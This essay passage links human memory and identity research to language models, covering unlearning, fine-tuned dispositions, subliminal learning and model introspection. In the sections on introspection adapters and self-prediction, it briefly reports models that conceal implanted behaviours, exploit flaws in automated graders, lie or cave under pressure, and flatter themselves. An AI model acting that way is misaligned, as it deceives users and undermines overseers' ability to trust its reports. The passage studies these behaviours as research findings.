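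Strawson also says that only the effects of the past on the present matter to him, "not the past as such". He sympathises with the Earl of Shaftesbury, who didn't mind losing his memory as long as he kept his character. But suppose a man broke a friend's jaw at twenty and has since forgotten it. Even if he is now very gentle, his friend can still expect an apology, and the man's present character doesn't settle whether he owes one. Strawson might agree, because he accepts that his past has some special moral relevance to him.

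His essay gives a reason to think that if forgotten experience has made someone kind, she doesn't need to recall it for the kindness to be fully her own. But the essay isn't evidence that forgotten experience shapes anyone. Being Episodic is also not the same as being forgetful, since he notes that John Updike had a powerful memory and yet constantly felt that he was just beginning.

### Judgements about people with dementia

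Philosophers have mostly tested these views on imaginary cases, but many families have to decide whether a relative with dementia is still the same person. For *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) recruited 248 people through online support groups, and about three quarters of them described a spouse or partner. The patients had frontotemporal dementia, which often makes people dishonest, tactless or cold; Alzheimer's disease, which typically damages memory; or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement.

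The table gives the average answers to some of the questions.

| Question | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? (1 = not at all, 5 = completely) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| How deep are the changes? (0 = superficial, 100 = they change who the person is) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? (1 = not at all, 4 = all the time) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
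| How much does the illness impair daily life? | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

Families saw much more change in people with frontotemporal dementia than in people with ALS, but disability does not explain the difference, because the diseases impaired daily life about equally. Strohminger and Nichols asked how much each patient had changed on 64 traits. They compared the 15 traits most closely related to morality with the 15 least related to it, in a statistical model that also included memory loss, language problems, depression, difficulty with movement and the length of the illness. With the other factors held constant, one standard deviation more change in moral traits was associated with 0.73 standard deviations more change in perceived identity, compared with 0.15 for language problems. Memory loss, depression and changes in the non-moral traits had no measurable effect.

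This is strong evidence that moral character matters a great deal to families, but weaker evidence that memory doesn't. The main model combined 15 answers about moral traits and allowed for errors in measuring them, whereas families rated memory loss on a single scale from 0 to 4, and such a crude measure tends to make a real effect look smaller. Strohminger and Nichols tried to reduce this problem by asking the families of patients with either dementia more detailed questions and analysing those groups separately. Another problem is that the same person rated both the patient's character and his identity. A wife who feels she is living with a stranger may therefore judge her husband less kind than he is. Ratings of his kindness from a nurse or a friend would have been a useful check.

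In his 2012 defence of "amnesic selves", the philosopher Carl Craver asks whether people without episodic memory still have what we ordinarily expect a self to have, rather than how they seem to others. Much of his case concerns K.C., who knew what he was like, had stable preferences and could work out what other people believed. When K.C. had to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, he gave about as much weight to the future as other people do. Someone who had lost his self should not have cared how much money he would receive later.

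K.C. grew up with a normal memory, so people with developmental amnesia, such as H.C., are better evidence that a self can form without much episodic memory. We could still define a self as something that recalls its own past. K.C. would then not have had one, but that definition wouldn't identify anything he lacked apart from the memories.

Psychologists also disagree about what people mean when they say that a patient is no longer the same person. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argue in *Nothing Personal* (2018) that many experiments confuse identity with similarity. The classic example is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman. Shoemaker and Tobia recount in *Personal Identity* that an explosion in 1848 drove an iron rod through his skull, and that after he recovered he struck many people as different. His friends said that he was "no longer Gage". They probably meant that he was very unlike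 his old self, and can hardly have thought that he was literally a different man.

In a reply, De Freitas and colleagues (2018) argue that the simplest interpretation of the findings is that people think moral goodness defines a person, so a person who loses it no longer exists. But the same speaker can talk about someone as both gone and still existing. Urminsky and Bartels imagine someone who says, without feeling any inconsistency, that she lost her grandmother a long time ago and that she visited her today. She could not have visited her grandmother if her grandmother no longer existed in any sense.

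Strohminger and Nichols's questions don't settle whether a patient is still the same person, since a husband can seem like a stranger and still be the man one married. Their results still matter for families, because they found that how much a patient seemed to have become someone else statistically accounted for the link between his disease and the deterioration of the relationship. But a wife who says her husband is gone doesn't usually conclude that she is free to remarry or that his pension should stop. If she did, other people would need a reason besides her feeling to agree.

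Families' judgements are even less informative about where a person's character came from. A woman may say that her husband is still himself because he is still kind. She would say so whether he owes his kindness to an aunt who looked after him before he was three or was likely to turn out kind whoever looked after him.

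## Language models and the training they cannot recall

A language model is a computer program that continues text by predicting what comes next. Researchers can copy a model, train each copy on different examples, and compare how the copies behave. They can also keep every example they used. Nobody can run a comparable test on the kind husband by raising him twice, once with his aunt and once without her. The cause of a model's disposition is therefore often much clearer than the cause of a person's fear of dogs, even though the finished model cannot look up the examples that formed it.

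### One step of training

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. A large model calculates these probabilities using billions of numbers called weights. During training, another program shows the model some text, compares its prediction with the token that came next, and changes the weights to make that token slightly more probable next time.

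Suppose that a tiny model can continue "The dog" only with "barked" or "slept", and that a single weight w determines the probability p of "barked":

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

When the weight w is 0, the model gives "barked" a probability p of 0.5 after "The dog". The first training text is "The dog barked". The size of the error, called the loss, is −ln p, which is 0.69 here and would be 0 if the model had been certain of "barked". To reduce the loss, the training program adds 0.1 × (1 − p), or 0.05, to w, and p rises to about 0.512. The 0.1 is the learning rate, which the developers choose. The next text is "The dog slept", so the program subtracts 0.1 × p, or about 0.051, and w ends at about −0.001.

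The model has now processed two sentences but stores no record of them, only the number w, which is almost back at its starting value. If the sentences had come in the other order, w would have ended at about +0.001, so someone who measured it precisely enough could still tell the two orders apart. In a real model, each example slightly changes many weights, and later examples change the same ones again. As with the animal that stored a running average, a change can last even when nothing stored identifies its cause.

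After training, a language model works from its weights and the text in its context window. Some products also let a model search documents or notes from earlier conversations, but these are not a record of its training.

### What remains of an example

Verbatim memorisation is the main exception. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, note that language models can memorise snippets of their training text, which sometimes exposes private or copyrighted material. If a model continues a passage word for word when somebody types the first line, it held a dormant record of the passage and the line cued it. But the model gives no sign of when the passage appeared in its training, much as a person can recite a poem without remembering having learned it.

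The developer's dataset is an external record, like the hospital note about the stitches in the woman's hand. It can show that a model was trained on a certain text, even if no trace of that text remains in the weights.

Developers sometimes want a model to forget something, but retraining it from scratch without the relevant text is very expensive. Instead they use "unlearning", which is further training that makes the unwanted answers less likely. A model that stops giving those answers may still contain the information.

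Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, tested this with a model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made it unlearn ten of the authors until it no longer gave their full names. Then they trained it briefly on one of two sets of questions. The first set asked other things about the same ten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The second asked for the full names of different authors, using the same wording as the unlearned questions.

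The second set restored the forgotten names better than the first for all three unlearning methods tested. In one comparison, the first set restored none of the names after many training steps, while the second began to restore them after a few. The second set did not contain the forgotten names, so the model must have kept information about them in its weights. An answer counted only if the full name was exactly right, so guessing "Al-Kuwaiti" for an author born in Kuwait City was not enough.

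The first set did worse even though it contained the names. Yoon and colleagues found that training on a similarly worded question changes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten question itself. Unlearning had apparently suppressed answers to questions of that form more than it had removed the facts. When the researchers reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning them, the names were harder to restore.

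Whether such a record is dormant or inaccessible depends on what it takes to bring it back. Yoon and colleagues report that other researchers have recovered unlearned information by rephrasing a question or translating it into another language, so in those models the information was only dormant. In models that Xu and colleagues describe, neither cleverly worded prompts nor five examples of the forgotten material restored performance, but brief retraining did. That information was inaccessible, because only someone able to change the weights could recover it.

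That conclusion needs caution. The prompts failed in models that had become bad at nearly everything, including material they were supposed to retain, and such models might fail to produce information they still contained. Retraining can also supply the missing information again. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a model's accuracy on unlearned material fell from 78.9 per cent to between 66 and 71 per cent, and one pass of retraining on the same material brought it back to about 77. That may be a savings effect, but the retraining also gave the model the answers. Yoon and colleagues' second set of questions avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that a record can survive unlearning.

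Xu and colleagues also report one case in which a model seemed to have lost the unlearned material for good without losing much else. They say "seemingly" because another method might still recover the material, just as another cue might bring back the memory of the bite.

### Training a model to react

A model could learn facts such as the names of invented authors without changing its general behaviour. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tried to form something closer to a character. They started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that many of a person's reactions come from a few core beliefs about herself, such as that she is worthless. If training a model on some of these reactions gives it the belief behind them, its other reactions should change too.

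Wu and colleagues collected everyday situations, such as a late bus, and had another language model write six immediate reactions to each, as if by someone who believed she was worthless, unlovable or incapable, or by someone who believed the opposite. Words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2 per cent of the reactions. They then made six versions of each of ten models and trained each version on a few hundred reactions reflecting a single belief.

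The test used 96 situations written by clinicians, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The researchers counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. They concentrated on kinds of question that had not appeared in training, such as how the model would cope with a problem, what it would notice and how it would explain an event. Before training, the models chose the reply that matched any one belief 16.7 per cent of the time on average. Afterwards, they chose the reply that matched their training 31 to 41 per cent of the time.

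All six versions had seen the same situations, so the differences between them came from the replies. Three of the models also had versions trained on neutral replies, which did not show the same shift. The shift therefore depended on the content of the training, which makes it more like a fear learned from a bite than the effects of a concussion.

Some of the effects appeared in tasks quite different from the training. None of the training examples had asked a factual question, yet versions trained on the reactions of an "incapable" person answered "I don't know" to factual questions more often than the "capable" versions did. On questions that both versions could answer correctly, they chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. When the researchers removed that option, both versions gave about the same number of correct answers. Training had made the models less likely to answer without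 noticeably reducing their ability to answer correctly.

This effect is broader than preferring one cartoon character to another. It persisted when the researchers told the models that they were helpful assistants instead of ordinary people talking to a counsellor, though the shift on the questionnaire shrank to between 44 and 88 per cent of its original size. But one analysis weakens the questionnaire results. For one model, Wu and colleagues replaced each situation with a neutral opening, scored the same replies again, and subtracted these scores from the originals. The shift fell from about 22 percentage points to 6, and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. Much of what the model had acquired was a readiness to choose certain sentences in any situation, whereas a timid person is timid about particular things. The "I don't know" answers are better evidence of a disposition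 because the model was not choosing among sentences about itself when it gave them.

The researchers did not test whether contrary evidence would weaken the belief, or whether the belief would last through a long conversation. They could produce most of the same behaviour without training by describing the belief in the prompt. Similarly, a person may avoid answering because she has just read that she is incompetent or because of schooling she has forgotten, and an observer who saw only her answers could not tell which.

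A model can also acquire a broad tendency from practice in making choices. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) gave two models everyday situations with four numbered responses. They trained some versions to output only the number of a suspicious response and others only the number of a withdrawn one, using 1,000 examples for each. When a neighbour looks at the house, for example, the suspicious response is to close the blinds. After training, the models also completed open-ended sentences more negatively, and the suspicious versions changed in different ways from the withdrawn ones. The models produced only digits in training, but the examples included the full wording of the suspicious responses, so their new vocabulary may have come partly from that wording. Milano and Marocco also gave the models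 psychiatric questionnaires, but point out that nobody has validated these for machines.

### A preference carried by numbers

In the experiments on reactions, a person could read the training data and reasonably guess their effect. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case where this is impossible, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, then train another copy, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the cat, and does so much more often than before this training.

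The instruction about cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. The student starts with the same weights, and it can match those numbers by changing its weights in a direction that also favours cats. The numbers need not have any meaningful connection to cats. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to the weights of two models before copying them into teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in the other. Noise should have weakened it if the preference had passed through a meaningful association, such as cats having nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe conclude that accidental connections shared by teacher and student play a crucial part.

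The student does not always acquire exactly the teacher's preference. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much training increased the student's probability of giving each of 30 answers, such as 30 colours. With a teacher that preferred emerald, the probability of "green" could increase by a larger factor than the probability of "emerald". In about three quarters of 900 comparisons, the probability of some other answer increased more than that of the teacher's preferred answer.

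Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that the whole effect depends on a particular method of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. The cheaper method, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a restricted correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here α controls the size of the correction, and B and A are two narrow tables of numbers. Their width r, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table of weights, full fine-tuning can adjust a million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts only 16,000.

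Subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. With full fine-tuning the effect disappeared. It also depended on the opening instructions. Nief and colleagues trained one student with instructions that began "You are ChatGPT". When tested with the same instructions, it named a wolf in 97.9 per cent of its answers, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. When the test instructions began "You are Qwen", it named a wolf in only 0.9 per cent. A preference that appears only when someone addresses the model by a particular name is a disposition, but its trigger is much too narrow for a character trait.

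The later work does not settle whether they are right about LoRA. Hadley and Gultepe found strong subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, a model in which Nief and colleagues had found none, so the effect is more common than Nief and colleagues' results suggest. But Hadley and Gultepe used LoRA, and so did Zhao and Zhong, so neither study shows that the effect can survive full fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues obtained their most consistent results by fine-tuning OpenAI's models through the company's own service, and OpenAI does not disclose which method that service uses. (Wu and colleagues and Milano and Marocco also used LoRA, although a belief that has similar effects when it is merely written in the prompt is unlikely to be a by-product of the method.)

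Where subliminal learning does occur, a complete record of the training data may not be enough to identify the cause. A person could read every number in the dataset and find no reference to cats. Researchers have tried to find the cause with data attribution, which estimates how much each part of the training data contributed to a model's behaviour. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, a paper from September 2026, found that it could not do so reliably. Most of the methods correctly identified the most influential tokens. But training on the tokens they ranked as least influential sometimes produced as much subliminal learning as training on a random selection, so discarding the tokens ranked as most influential would not have made the rest safe.

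### What a model can report about itself

A model may be able to describe a disposition it has acquired. In "Tell me about yourself" (January 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples that showed a behaviour, such as choosing the riskier of two options, without describing it. They reported that the models then described themselves accordingly, for example as inclined to take risks. A model might do this without any record of the examples, just as K.C. could rate himself as quiet without recalling a single day when he was quiet.

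Language models' descriptions of their own behaviour are often unreliable, and Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve them in *Introspection Adapters*. They made hundreds of versions of one model and gave each a known behaviour, such as introducing mistakes when asked to correct spelling. Then they trained a single LoRA adapter to make each version describe its own behaviour. They could add the same adapter to versions it had not been trained on.

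The hardest test used 56 models with hidden behaviours that other researchers had trained them not to confess. An automated investigator with ten guesses per model identified the behaviour 59 per cent of the time using the adapter and 53 per cent using the next-best tool. A separate test used three smaller models with behaviours of the same kinds as those in the adapter's training. Fewer than 10 per cent of descriptions were correct without the adapter, compared with 38 per cent in the smallest model and 77 per cent in the largest with it.

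The weights therefore contain information about a model's dispositions that ordinary questions often fail to bring out. But the adapter produces descriptions of behaviour, and nothing in these results suggests that the models could describe the training examples that caused it. One model had learned 52 ways of exploiting flaws in an automated grader. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but never mentioned their common aim. The adapter also produces false reports. In about 16 per cent of their answers, some models claimed a tendency to underperform on purpose that they did not have.

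A correct self-description can also come from general knowledge. Suppose a model accurately predicts that it will give up correct answers under pressure more often in philosophy than in arithmetic. This need not reflect self-knowledge, because if most AI assistants do the same, anyone who had read about them could have made that prediction without knowing anything about this model. Klein and colleagues dealt with the same problem when they compared D.B.'s description of himself with other families' descriptions of their elderly parents.

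In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) made this comparison for nine kinds of behaviour, including lying under pressure and giving in to a user who is wrong. They measured how often each of twelve models showed the behaviour under different conditions, then compared these rates with several predictions. Some of the twelve were the same model with and without extra reasoning.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
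|---|---|
| The model, given a general description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown how it had behaved in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the same questions but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the same questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

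Models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general, and the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 was not significant. If they had special knowledge of themselves, asking about themselves should have produced better predictions. A model's answers also fitted other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own. The most noticeable effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering. Where a high rate would be harmful, their estimates were about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

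Models mostly find the same school subjects difficult. Only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation in the test of those subjects was specific to a model, so even perfect self-knowledge could barely have beaten the baseline. In tests of whether models follow a company's rules while using its software, up to 97 per cent was specific to a model. Failure on those tests is therefore stronger evidence of poor self-knowledge, though the models saw only the beginning of each long interaction and had to guess how it would continue.

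The work on adapters used unusual behaviours that researchers had deliberately implanted and models that had extra training in describing them, so Blandfort and Pawar's results don't contradict it. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at describing the behaviour in the records, but the training changed how they behaved, so they were partly describing what they had been like before. Patients whose self-ratings fitted their former selves made a similar mistake.

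### A model's account of its own training

If someone asks a language model how it came to be polite, it may answer that its developers first trained it on a large collection of text and then adjusted it using people's ratings. This may well be true, but the model could have produced the same answer after reading articles about how companies train such models. Its developers may also have trained it to give that answer, or included the facts in the instructions that precede a conversation. It would then be like the man who knows from his parents that he visited the CN Tower.

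*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) proposes conditions that rule out cases like this. A model's report about its internal state must be accurate and must depend on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The dependence must also be internal, which excludes a model that infers its state from its own earlier answers. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its developers trained it to say so. The statement is accurate but does not depend on the model inspecting how it works.

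Accounts of remembering are especially easy for a language model to imitate, because its training text includes many people describing what they recall and how they feel about it. People confabulate about their own choices even without such examples to copy. A model's moving story about its early training would therefore be weak evidence that it recalled anything.

Lindsey's own experiments provide somewhat better evidence about a model's present state. While a model was running, he added the pattern of activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. The two best models named the right concept about 20 per cent of the time when he chose well where and how strongly to add the pattern. But these patterns were present while the model answered, so a model could detect them perfectly and still have no access to a training step from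 months earlier.

A test of recall would have to ask for something a model could get only from its own training. For example, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same hundred invented stories, in opposite orders, and ask each copy which of two stories came first. No article could contain the answer, and the researchers could check it against their own record. A copy that was right much more than half the time would have some access to its history. Even then, it might not remember the order but infer it, judging the story it could repeat more fluently to be the more recent, as a person may judge that a faded photograph is old without remembering when it was taken.

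### Whether training is experience

In a thin sense, an experience is any input that alters later behaviour. Engineers often use the word this way when they say that machines learn from experience, and this sense is close to the broad sense of "memory" that covers any change in an agent's behavioural tendencies. Training counts as experience under this definition. Wu and colleagues' models also meet a stricter one, because different reactions produced correspondingly different dispositions.

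One objection is that the definition is too broad. When a locksmith changes a lock to fit a new key, he changes how the lock will respond, in a way that depends on the key, but nobody would call this the lock's experience. A defender of the definition could require that the system also respond sensibly to new cases, which the lock does not do but the "incapable" models did when they declined questions unlike anything in their training.

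It is also unclear whether training happens to the model in the right way to count as its own experience. A separate program calculates the error and changes the weights, and developers normally remove that program after training. When a dog bites a child, processes in her own brain make the changes that follow. Someone who thinks this difference matters can say that developers form a model much as a sculptor forms a statue. Others will reply that a child has no more control over the connections in her brain than a model has over its weights, and that the mechanism's location makes no difference to what she learns from the bite.

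Even people who accept the thin sense of "experience" may want to treat the first stage of training differently. A new model's weights are random and it has no settled way of responding to anything, so its first training might be better described as creating the learner than as something that happened to it. Fine-tuning fits the idea of experience better, because the model can already hold a conversation and the new examples change how it does so. There may be no sharp boundary between the two stages, just as there is none in the development of an infant's brain.

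In the more demanding sense, an experience must be felt by a conscious subject. The bite hurt the girl, and that is part of what people mean when they call it an experience. Some philosophers think consciousness depends on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of, so a language model could in principle be conscious. Others think it requires a living body, or at least something much more like a brain than a language model is, and would deny that any amount of text could hurt or please such a program. Wu and colleagues make no claim about experience, and Lindsey says that his experiments do not address whether a model has any. Asking the models can't settle the question either, because a model with no inner life could have learned to describe one from human writing.

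Someone who thinks a model might be conscious while it reads a user's message has reason to think it might also be conscious during training, because it processes training text with much the same calculation. The only step that an ordinary conversation lacks is the adjustment of the weights afterwards, which may be no more conscious than the changes in a sleeping person's brain. Someone who thinks consciousness requires a body will deny that the model is conscious in either case.

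Even if training involves conscious experience, it is odd to say that the model has forgotten it, because the model may never have been able to report it. The woman probably could have described the bite, in a two-year-old's words, on the evening it happened. Researchers can pause a model's training after any step and question it. The model would give a slightly higher probability to the words it had just processed, but that doesn't show it could report having processed them. In this respect a model is more like the amnesic patient Boswell than like the woman.
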